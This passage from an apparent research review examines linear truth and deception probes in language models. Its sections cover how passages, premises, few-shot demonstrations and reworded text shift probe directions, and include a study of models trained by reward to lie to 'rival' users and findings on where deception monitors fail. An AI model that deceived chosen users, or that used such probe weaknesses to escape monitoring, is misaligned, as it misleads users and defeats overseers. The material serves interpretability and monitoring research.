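Adarsh and colleagues kept the task fixed and added a passage. Each statement appears in four prompts, two with the passage and two without. In each pair, the model is told to answer "Yes" in one prompt and "No" in the other. They take the hidden state from the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

Let $v_{nc}$ be the hidden state for the correct answer minus the one for the wrong answer without a passage, and $v_c$ the same difference with one. The angle and the relative magnitude are

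$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_c^{\top}v_{nc}}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_{nc}\rVert}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert v_c\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{nc}\rVert^2}.$$

Both are calculated for each statement and then averaged.

Suppose each hidden state has two entries. Without a passage, the correct answer is at (5, 1) and the wrong one at (1, 1), so $v_{nc} = (4, 0)$. With the passage, they are at (6, 5) and (3, 1), so $v_c = (3, 4)$. The cosine similarity is 12/(4 × 5) = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. The relative magnitude is 25/16, or about 1.56.

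The formula squares the lengths, so the distance between the two answers has grown by only a quarter, from 4 to 5. Along the original direction, it has shrunk from 4 to 3. A relative magnitude above 1 therefore doesn't mean an existing probe will work better.

The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and more similar in the middle layers. The angle between them began to fall around layer 9 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, but only at layers 14 to 16 in the smaller models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, where it was smallest between layers 20 and 25. The angle did not reach zero in any model. The relative magnitude usually peaked in the middle layers, then settled, most often slightly above 1.

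One dataset, ConflictQA, has both a supporting and a conflicting passage for each statement. The table gives the relative magnitude at the last layer and how much larger the angle was than with a passage taken from another statement.

| Model | Magnitude, supporting | Magnitude, conflicting | Extra angle, supporting | Extra angle, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.34 | 1.20 | −10.3° | 13.0° |
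| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.1° | 12.5° |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.06 | 0.98 | −9.1° | −0.8° |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.16 | 1.26 | −1.8° | 2.0° |

Conflicting passages changed the direction more than unrelated ones did in the two larger models, but supporting passages did not. Much of the angle in this dataset therefore comes from having any passage at all. The comparison is less certain because the smaller models may not know the facts that a passage is meant to support or contradict, as Adarsh and colleagues note, and because the researchers kept only statements for which a model gave the requested answers in all four prompts. Llama-3.1-8B gave the requested answer in only 41% of cases with a supporting passage and 51% with a conflicting one.

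A more basic problem is that neither measure depends on the truth labels. If a statement's label were wrong, $v_c$ and $v_{nc}$ would both change sign, but the angle and relative magnitude would stay the same. For a true statement, each vector is the difference between a prompt that requests "Yes" and one that requests "No". In the notation of the earlier sections, this difference is $2(w + t)$, where $w$ is the effect of the requested word and $t$ is the effect of correctness.

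If $w$ were three times as long as $t$ and perpendicular to it, and the passage replaced $w$ with a vector of the same length perpendicular to both, the cosine similarity would be 1/10, an angle of about 84 degrees, even though $t$ had not changed. These results are good evidence that a passage changes how a model represents the answer it has been told to give, but much weaker evidence that the passage changes a truth direction.

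Adarsh and colleagues also trained ordinary probes with labels, which were most accurate in the middle layers. So the hidden states do contain information about truth. Measuring the angle between these probes with and without a passage would be closer to Poulis and colleagues' comparison.

### Premises before a statement

Schouten and colleagues used much shorter additions. In their second dataset, the prompt contains a school science question, one or more premises and a proposed answer, as in this made-up example:

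```
You are given the following question:
> Which of these is a mammal? (A) Shark (B) Dolphin
The statement "Dolphins feed their young with milk." is correct.
Answering the question with "(A) Shark" is incorrect.
```

They trained probes at the final word, "correct" or "incorrect", of prompts with and without the premises. To test whether a probe responds to a premise for the right reason, they replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated premise.

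Suppose a probe gives an answer a probability of 0.50 with no premise, 0.70 after a relevant premise and 0.68 after an unrelated one. The relevant premise changes the probability by 0.20 and the unrelated one by 0.18, so the error is 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. An ideal probe would have an error of 0, and an error of 1 means that the unrelated premise changed the probability as much as the relevant one. The table shows the most accurate logistic probes for Llama-2-7B in the 2024 preprint.

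| Training prompts | Mean score, supported answers | Mean score, contradicted answers | Error, random characters | Error, unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without premises | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| With premises | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The first probe separates the answers well, but not necessarily because of the premises. The supported answers in this dataset are also the correct ones, so the model may have already learned them. The errors are more informative, because random characters changed the score of the probe trained without premises as much as relevant information did.

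Training with premises roughly halved the errors, but they remained large. It also gave the probe a new cue, since every premise in its training set was relevant and marked as correct. Such a probe could learn to detect whether an answer fits the preceding text, which is not always the same as whether the answer is true.

Schouten and colleagues also marked premises as incorrect, to test whether the probe's scores depend on what the prompt asserts or on what the model already encodes about the premise. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, instruction tuning moved the scores toward what the prompt asserted. If this also holds for demonstrations, their labels could affect a truth probe more in an instruction-tuned model than in its base version.

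### What may carry over to few-shot prompts

The unrelated premises most resemble demonstrations, because each is a statement followed by a verdict, placed before the item and irrelevant to its truth. Demonstrations may therefore change a probe's score for an individual item even when all their labels are correct. It is less clear whether they also change how the probe ranks items, and so its AUROC.

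A few-shot prompt usually ends in a cue such as "This statement is:". The controls by Poulis and colleagues suggest that a probe trained at the end of that cue would probably have a different direction from one trained on bare statements, and that a probe trained at the full stop of the final statement might have a more similar one. But demonstrations could change the hidden state at the full stop in a way that one question does not, because they show the model that a label comes soon after each statement.

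To test this, a researcher would run the same statements with zero, two and eight demonstrations and read the activations at both positions in every layer. Replacing the demonstrations with unrelated text of the same length would control for the extra words. The researcher should also train two probes on separate halves of the data from a single template, since the angle between them shows how far directions differ by chance.

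### When a large angle does not matter

A nearly perpendicular pair of directions does not necessarily rule out a shared representation of truth. The bare-statement probes that Bao and colleagues applied to few-shot questions also worked on zero-shot questions, passages and summaries. In Llama-3.1-8B, they generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. This supports a shared direction, although the MMLU probes may have overfitted because they had only about 4,000 training examples for hidden states with 4,096 entries.

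There is a mathematical reason why transfer can survive a large angle. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every entry of the hidden state the same weight, but a probe's scores depend only on entries that vary in the data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore weights the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}}.$$

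This measure is called Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For example, the probes $u = (1, 2)$ and $v = (1, -2)$ have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.6, an angle of about 127 degrees. If the first entry has a variance of 9 in the test data, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the probes' weighted similarity is 8.96/9.04, or about 0.99. The probes would rank almost every pair of items the same way, because the entry on which they disagree hardly varies.

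Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well each measure accounts for transfer between datasets. On ten truth datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, a straight-line fit to the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, against 44% for the ordinary one. Across all the models, layers and topics they tried, the weighted measure explained at least 93%, while the ordinary one explained as little as 6%.

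They also derived why the relationship is so close. Let $s$ be the difference between a probe's average scores for true and false items, divided by the spread of scores within each group. With balanced classes, normally distributed scores and well-separated groups,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the second probe is the best linear probe for the test data. If $s = 2$, the AUROC is about 0.92 and the weighted similarity about 0.71. If $s = 0$, they are 0.5 and 0. Both quantities rise with $s$ and level off in a similar way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

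The weighted similarity is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new format, and a researcher with those labels could measure the AUROC directly. The relationship is also weaker when the second probe is a difference of means, with the weighted similarity explaining 79% of the variation.

Poulis and colleagues report only ordinary cosine similarities, so their angles alone cannot show that the bare-statement direction is useless for questioned statements. For single facts, the directions were nearly perpendicular, but the AUROC fell sharply only at some layers, which supports the case for a shared direction. The counting results are evidence against it, because bare-statement probes did consistently worse on questioned statements there, and that fall in AUROC does not depend on how similarity is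 measured.

The reading position may explain why Bao and colleagues found better transfer. Their probes read the last token of the combined question and proposed answer, so the text being judged was already complete, as it is at the end of a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues read after the word "Answer", before any reply. When they moved the reading position back to the end of the statement, the directions agreed closely again.

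## When truth and the expected answer coincide in training

Poulis and colleagues put questions around their statements that always called for a positive answer when the statement was true, so their probes may have tracked the expected answer instead of truth. Dylan Jayabahu demonstrates this problem in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, using a game where a language model should tell the truth to allies and lie to rivals. A probe trained only on ally prompts ranked the truth almost perfectly backwards on rival prompts, while a probe trained on both kinds ranked the same hidden states correctly. The prompts contain no demonstrations, but the argument depends only on whether truth and the expected answer coincide in training, so it extends to few-shot prompts.

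### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Each prompt states a secret bit, and a user then asks for it, claiming to be an ally or a rival. In one example, the system prompt sets an access flag to 1. The user claims to be an ally, asks for the flag's value and gives a code for the reply, L for 0 and K for 1. The matching rival prompt only replaces "ally" with "rival".

| Label | Ally prompt | Rival prompt |
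|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Output letter | K | L |

The prescribed answer is the one the rules of the game require, whatever the model replies. Each prompt has a new pair of letters and a new assignment of those letters to values, so a probe can't predict the answer from the letter.

Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a truthful answer to an ally, 1.5 for a false answer to a rival, and penalties for the opposite choices. Others received only an instruction to lie to rivals. Jayabahu trained a logistic probe at each layer on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its answer letter.

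### Why ally prompts cannot identify a truth probe

The true bit and the prescribed answer are equal on every ally prompt. A probe trained on ally prompts to predict the true bit is identical to one trained to predict the prescribed answer, because both are trained on the same vectors with the same labels. Testing on new ally prompts can't show which label the probe tracks. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing.

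On rival prompts, the two labels are opposites. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score for a random rival prompt whose true bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score for one whose true bit is 0. Counting ties as half, the AUROC for truth is

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_0).$$

The prescribed answer is 0 where the true bit is 1 and 1 where it is 0, so the two groups trade places:

$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_0).$$

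One score must be higher than the other or equal to it, so

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1.$$

A probe that scores 0.006 as a truth probe therefore scores 0.994 as a prescribed-answer probe. This follows from the labels alone and would hold for any model.

The argument does not determine which label a particular probe follows. A simplified model shows what might. Let the hidden state be

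$$h = y\,t + e\,x,$$

where $y$ is $+1$ if the true bit is 1 and $-1$ if it is 0, $e$ is the same for the answer the model is about to give, and $t$ and $x$ are perpendicular. With an ally, $e = y$, so the difference of means is $\theta = 2(t + x)$. With a rival, a model that always lies has $e = -y$, and the probe's score is

$$\theta^{\top}h = 2y\,\big(\lVert t\rVert^2 - \lVert x\rVert^2\big).$$

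On rival prompts, the AUROC is 1 if the truth signal $t$ is stronger than the answer signal $x$, and 0 if it is weaker. On ally prompts, it is 1 in both cases. Training on equal numbers of ally and rival prompts, labelled by the true bit, cancels $x$ and gives $\theta = 2t$, which classifies both kinds of prompt correctly.

### Ally-only and mixed training

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B after reinforcement learning, when it gave a false answer to every rival in the evaluation. At the final layer, the ally-only probe averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts over three training runs, while the mixed probe scored 1.000 in all three. The table compares the two probes at the final layer in several models, all tested with randomised letter codes.

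| Model | How it learned to lie | False answers to rivals | Ally-only AUROC | Mixed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, three runs | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other settings | Reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
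| Mistral-7B | Reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had each learned to give rivals the same value every time, which looks like inconsistent lying. Llama always answered 1, which is false about half the time. In the simplified model, a constant answer adds the same amount to every rival score and does not change their ranking, which would explain why the ally-only probes did not invert here. Jayabahu leaves open whether the inverted probes follow the prescribed answer or the model's own, because the two rarely differ in a model that plays well.

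The inversion also depends on the layer. In the main experiment, the ally-only probe still ranked rival prompts correctly at layer 16 of 42. In one run, its AUROC fell from 0.354 at layer 26 to 0.008 at layer 27. The mixed probe's AUROC reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there.

An earlier experiment with similar labels found less of a problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer truthfully when "Alice" was in the prompt and untruthfully when "Bob" was. Probes trained on Alice's prompts kept predicting the true labels on Bob's, even though the model answered untruthfully. These results are from the earliest layer where a probe could predict the answer well. Together, the two studies suggest that a probe trained only in truthful contexts is more reliable in earlier layers, though a researcher who has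 only truthful examples can't check at which layer it becomes unreliable.

Jayabahu's mixed training set included rival prompts with truth labels, but it was also twice as large as the ally-only set, at about 700 prompts. The smaller set is unlikely to explain the inversion, since too little data should push the AUROC towards 0.5 rather than 0, and the ally-only probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 at earlier layers with the same number of examples. But because the experiment didn't compare training sets of equal size, it doesn't show how much of the mixed probe's advantage comes from separating the labels.

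In four reward-trained models, the mixed probe and the ally-only probe had directions with cosine similarities between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer. The mixed probe is therefore not the ally-only probe with its sign reversed, which would give a similarity of −1.

### A bit the model has to work out

The more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe that recovers it may be detecting a digit copied from the prompt. This is much easier than detecting whether a claim about the world is true.

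In a second version of the game, the model has to work out the bit. One prompt puts 74 items in queue P and 21 in queue Q, and defines the bit as 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts use "more than" or put the larger number second. In a Gemma-2-9B model with an instruction to lie to rivals, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, it was readable by layer 4, so the delay suggests the probe was not reading a copied digit.

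This is weaker support than the main result because the model played badly. In one run it answered 73% of ally prompts correctly and lied to 55% of rivals. The ally-only probe fell to 0.374 at its lowest, well short of a full reversal. Jayabahu also tried three times to train models on this version with rewards, but none learned to treat allies and rivals differently.

The probe also inverted completely in a control with no false labels. Every training prompt used the "more than" rule, so the true bit always matched whether the first number was larger. The probe scored 1.000 at layers 16 and 20 on new prompts with that rule and 0.000 on prompts with the opposite rule. In this control, truth coincided in training with which number was larger rather than with the expected answer, and the probe tracked which number was larger.

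### One frozen probe or a new one for each prompt

The second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B with unchanged weights and a simpler game without letter codes. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the system prompt's instruction about rivals. The mildest was to consider whether revealing the value was wise, and the strictest was to lie to rivals without exception. One version served as the reference and the other 14 as the test.

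A separate refitted probe was trained on ally prompts under each of the 14 versions, and a single frozen probe was trained on ally prompts under the reference version. All the probes were scored on the same rival prompts at the final layer.

| Probe | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted for each version | 0.080 | 1.000 |
| Frozen from the reference version | 0.875 | 1.000 |

The frozen probe did not invert under any of the instructions, but a researcher who looked only at the refitted probes would conclude that some instructions reverse the model's representation of truth. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both classified every held-out ally prompt correctly.

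The simplified model can produce this pattern. Let $t$ have length 1, and let $x$ have length 0.5 under the reference version and 1.2 under a new one.

| Probe and test prompt | Score with an ally | Score with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probe, reference version | $2.5y$ | $1.5y$ |
| Frozen probe, new version | $3.2y$ | $0.8y$ |
| Refitted probe, new version | $4.88y$ | $-0.88y$ |

One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the truth signal is the same under both versions but the new version strengthens the answer signal. Refitting on ally prompts would then give the answer signal more weight, enough to reverse the ranking with rivals.

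The wording changed the hidden states even though the frozen probe remained stable. From layer 16 on, each of the 14 versions moved the hidden states further from the reference with rivals than with allies. The probe's stability shows only that the bit remained readable along the reference direction.

A frozen probe can also be more misleading than a refitted one. Jayabahu applied mixed probes trained on stated bits to bits that the model had to work out. On the reward-trained Gemma model, the frozen probe fell to 0.282 at layer 32, while a probe refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. The gap is large, although the two scores come from different sets of prompts and this model lied to only 23.5% of rivals on the new task. A researcher with only the frozen probe might have concluded that the bit was absent or reversed.

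Testing a frozen probe on a new prompt shows whether an existing detector works there, which matters to someone who plans to use it as a monitor. Refitting the probe with suitable labels shows whether a linear probe can detect truth on that prompt at all. Refitting only on truthful contexts is a poor way to compare prompts, because the hidden states can change at the same time as how much the probe tracks truth versus the expected answer.

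*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes the same comparison over the course of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A probe fitted on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while one refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. The original direction therefore worked less well on later models, but refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The remaining fall could mean that the hidden states held less information or that a linear probe could no longer extract it.

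Reporting both probes helps, as does stating which contexts each was trained on. Jayabahu reports that Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 deception probes with different pairs of system prompts and tested them all on the same data. The choice of training prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC.

### Probing for the instructed answer

Long and colleagues used the expected answer as the label for their probes, which avoided one ambiguity. They trained a separate probe on 5,000 examples for each layer under each of their truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts, which were all zero-shot.

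The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the more accurate of their two kinds of probe.

| Model and layer | Truthful | Neutral | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 16 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 79.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, layer 21 | 82.5 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

The argument that the factual signal survives relies on a single boundary in the middle layers that predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. Separate probes for each prompt can't establish that such a boundary exists. If it did exist, true statements would have to fall on one side of it under the neutral prompt and on the other under the deceptive prompt. An expected-answer probe behaves the same way, so the boundary would be little evidence of whether the factual signal survived.

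Training one linear probe on both the truthful and deceptive prompts, with truth as the label, would show whether a linear probe can detect truth in both contexts.

Models also sometimes give an answer other than the instructed one. Under the deceptive prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still answered 32% of negated statements correctly, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 44%. These cases could show whether a probe predicts the instructed answer or the model's actual answer.

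Long and colleagues also compared average hidden states after splitting them into many features, few of which are active at once. In Llama, the averages under truthful and deceptive instructions moved apart most sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under truthful and neutral instructions stayed close. But each average combines true and false statements, so a constant shift caused by words such as "dishonest" could produce the same result. The comparison therefore shows that the instruction changes the hidden states, but not that it flips the truth direction.

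### A few-shot set that separates the labels

Jayabahu's argument seems to extend to few-shot prompts, although none of these studies has tested it with demonstrations. When every demonstration is correct, the answer that continues the pattern is also the correct answer. In the two-demonstration Paris prompt, whenever a statement is true, TRUE is both the expected answer and the next label word. A probe trained on a thousand statements in that prompt could track truth, the expected answer, or the next label word, and testing it on new statements in the same prompt would not reveal which.

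Adding more demonstrations would not separate truth from the expected answer as long as all of them were correct. Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation for each label word, which removes the effect of the word but leaves truth and the expected answer aligned. If the frozen probe's predictions then inverted after demonstrations with swapped labels, the model might still represent truth as well as before.

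The remedy is to add examples on which the labels differ. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does this for correctness and the age of a fact. When a benchmark contains only easy questions about older facts and questions about events after a model's training data ends, nearly all the model's correct answers are about older facts. A correctness probe could then succeed by detecting a recent date in the question. The paper adds obscure old facts that the model gets wrong, so an older fact no longer implies a correct answer.

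For a few-shot prompt, the set needs both correct and swapped demonstrations, and letters whose meaning changes. This made-up prompt has swapped demonstrations:

```
Answer K if the statement is true and L if it is false.
The city of Lima is in Peru. Answer: L
The city of Oslo is in Kenya. Answer: K
The city of Paris is in France. Answer:
```

The first line is essential because, without it, nothing in the prompt would distinguish the demonstrations from correct examples of a code in which L means true. Combining two statements, two kinds of demonstration and two codes gives eight prompts. Here, the expected answer is the one that continues the pattern in the demonstrations.

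| Statement | Demonstrations | Letter for "true" | Truth | Expected answer | Expected letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Correct | K | True | True | K |
| Paris is in France | Correct | L | True | True | L |
| Paris is in France | Swapped | K | True | False | L |
| Paris is in France | Swapped | L | True | False | K |
| Paris is in Peru | Correct | K | False | False | L |
| Paris is in Peru | Correct | L | False | False | K |
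| Paris is in Peru | Swapped | K | False | True | K |
| Paris is in Peru | Swapped | L | False | True | L |

Any two of the last three columns agree in exactly half the rows, so a probe that tracked only the expected answer or only the letter would classify truth correctly in only half of them. Keeping only the four rows with correct demonstrations restores the original problem, because truth and the expected answer match in all of them.

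Here too, a linear probe given only the expected answer and the kind of demonstration would do no better than chance. The expected answer for a true statement is "true" after correct demonstrations and "false" after swapped ones, so no weighted sum of the two features ranks true statements above false ones in both cases. To beat chance, the probe must use something else that separates true statements from false ones, which could be truth, plausibility or the statements' wording.

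Researchers who build such a set know whether each statement is true, so they avoid a problem Jayabahu raises for monitors, which may have no labelled examples of a model lying. They still need to check how the model responds. It might follow the written code instead of the swapped demonstrations, or give the same answer every time, so they should count its replies separately for true and false statements. They should also keep all eight versions of a statement pair together in either the training set or the test set. An ally-only style comparison, which uses only correct demonstrations, should have as many training prompts as the mixed one.

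A probe also needs to be tested in a context that its training set does not include. Lampinen and colleagues' probe still inverted true and false after a conversation about chakras, even though it was trained on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. A probe trained on the few-shot set could first be tested on demonstrations with only some labels swapped, which would be easy, and then on a false conversation with no demonstrations, which would be harder.

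## Probes tested on text in a different format

The template changes in the earlier sections left the statement unchanged. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the statement itself by adding typos or rearranging its words, and found that truth probes usually did worse as the text became less familiar to the model. The change is often bigger for deception probes, because researchers train many of them on short factual sentences and then apply them to whole conversations or multiple-choice answers.

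A frozen probe may fail on text in a new format because the model represents truth differently there or because the probe learned the format of its training text. The failure alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so how to interpret it depends heavily on whether the researchers also trained a probe on the new text.

### Typos, word order and translation

Haller and colleagues used one dataset of simple true and false statements about topics such as cities and animals, and three question sets, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. They joined each question to one of its possible answers. They then altered the text in all four datasets in five ways, shown here on the Paris statement.

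| Change | Method | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random character edits | The ciy of Paris is inn France. |
| Punctuation noise | A stray symbol every 5 to 25 characters | The city o,f Paris is; in France!. |
| Word order | "Yoda speak", after the *Star Wars* character | In France, the city of Paris is. |
| Translation | Machine translation into French or Spanish | La ville de Paris est en France. |
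| Negation | An added "not" | The city of Paris is not in France. |

Negation is the only change that reverses the meaning, so it also swaps the truth labels.

For each altered version, the researchers trained new probes on the hidden state at the last token. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries. But the researchers chose the layer using the original text and kept it for the altered versions. If a model needs more layers to process a misspelt sentence, probes might still detect truth at a later layer. Poulis and colleagues found such a delay when a question came before the statement.

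Only one of the methods, P(True), used a few-shot prompt. The prompt contains six demonstrations, followed by a question about whether a statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two letters. P(True) measures the model's answer rather than its hidden states, so the study contains no probe trained on few-shot prompts.

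### How fast the probes got worse

To measure how unfamiliar a text is, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when a model gives the text's tokens low probabilities. For $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big).$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. The training text of the OLMo models is public, so the researchers could check this measure by counting how often six-token sequences occurred in it. Versions of the dataset whose sequences were more common in that text had lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69.

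Each version of a dataset gives one point on a graph of AUROC against average perplexity. The degradation slope, $\beta$, is the slope of the straight line through these points. A steep negative slope means that a probe's AUROC falls quickly as perplexity rises. The table shows slopes for the simple statements.

| Model | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
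| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements. The model's neural-network probe had a similar slope on TruthfulQA (−0.46) and steeper slopes on OpenBookQA (−0.77) and MMLU (−1.76).

Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardised, but some are as low as −5.30. A slope between two standardised variables equals their correlation, so it can't be lower than −1. The units are therefore unclear, which matters for the finding that the largest model had the least robust probes. For example, if AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.78 in two models, while perplexity rises from 20 to 120 in the smaller one and from 10 to 50 in the larger, the unscaled slopes are −0.002 for the smaller model and −0.005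 for the larger. The larger model then looks two and a half times as brittle, even though AUROC fell by the same amount in both.

Comparing methods within one model avoids this problem because the perplexities are the same. In the 70B model, the neural-network probe got worse about four times as fast as P(True). If both started from a similar AUROC, the model could still judge many altered statements that the probe could not classify. In that case, information about their truth must have reached the output, perhaps through a layer or token the probe didn't read.

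The nearly flat slopes for Gemma are also hard to interpret. Several of its linear probes had a slope of 0.00 on the question sets, which could mean that they were robust or that they were at chance on every version. Haller and colleagues excluded a 1B Llama model from their size comparison for a similar reason. Its AUROC on the original statements was only 0.59, so it had little room to fall.

Haller and colleagues also looked separately at MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly. The probe did better on these questions, but its slope was no flatter, at −0.67 compared with −0.53 for the full set. For P(True), the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59. They conclude that a right answer on a benchmark doesn't imply a robust representation. But the model had answered these questions before they were altered. A typo in a name could have stopped it from recognising what the question was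 about, so a better test would keep only the questions it still answered correctly after the change.

The decline had causes besides unfamiliar text. Translation lowered the AUROC sharply without measurably raising perplexity, though machine translation can introduce errors. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the newly trained probes, but P(True) got noticeably worse. Earlier researchers had seen frozen probes fail on negated statements, which Haller and colleagues attribute to the probes rather than the model's representation.

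### Reworded questions and answers

Two studies applied frozen probes to reworded text, with very different results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty" direction from the original TruthfulQA questions. In all five models, its AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 on the original wording to between 0.52 and 0.59 after the researchers replaced words, restructured the questions, or translated them into another language and back.

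In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained to detect correct answers still reached 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, a drop of about 7%. These rewordings were much milder, only adding a phrase such as "To be precise" before an unchanged answer. A frozen probe can evidently still work after a small change in format, but this result doesn't explain why the honesty direction failed after larger ones.

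### Training on pairs of instructions

Many deception probes are trained using pairs of instructions. In the default pair from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), one system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. The researchers insert the same factual sentence, such as one saying the blue whale is the largest mammal, as the reply to both. They average the hidden states over all but the last five tokens of the reply and train a logistic probe to predict which instruction preceded it.

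The comparison covered 57 such pairs. Sixteen targeted a particular kind of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration or an overt lie, and seven were controls about non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking. The other 34 varied the wording, for example by describing the model's identity or role.

Natarajan and colleagues built 2,000 probes for Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the factual sentences, the layer and the tokens averaged. They scored each probe on 150 replies, 50 from each of three deception datasets. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC came from each of these choices.

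| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual sentences | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The 70.6% therefore measures how much probes differed because of the instructions used to train them, not the effect of changing the prompt on which a finished probe runs.

The figure also depends on which options the researchers tried. If two instruction pairs give AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.80 at one layer, and 0.52 and 0.82 at another, the choice of pair explains more than 99% of the variation. If both pairs instead gave 0.50 at the second layer, the choice of pair would explain only a third. Natarajan and colleagues compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 in Gemma, which may be one reason the layer seemed to matter so little.

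The full test covered ten datasets of the model's own replies, including role-play, lies under pressure, disinformation and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, but it scored 0.984 on one dataset and 0.374, worse than chance, on another. The single probe that did best on the validation replies averaged 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that choice used the test results.

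A more convincing test used artificial datasets, each built around one of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe for the matching kind of deception beat the default probe on 12 of the datasets and ranked in the top three on eight. So knowing which kind of deception to look for helps, though not reliably.

Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten original datasets. The deceptive replies were therefore easy to separate from the honest ones, even where the instruction-pair probes failed. Some of that separation could come from features specific to a dataset, such as the wording of its prompts.

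### Deceptive intent and false statements

Both sides of an instruction pair contain the same statement, so its truth can't help the probe predict the label, as it can in a truth probe's training data. Leaving out the last five tokens removes the part that often determines whether the sentence is true. Natarajan and colleagues argue that the probe must learn the model's intention to deceive, which would explain why the choice of instructions matters much more than the choice of facts.

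Intent to deceive and falsehood often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model that learned the wrong date for a battle says something false when it repeats that date, but it doesn't intend to deceive. A seller who mentions a car's new tyres but not its broken gearbox deceives with a true statement. A perfect truth probe would flag only the wrong date, while a perfect intent probe would flag only the remark about the tyres.

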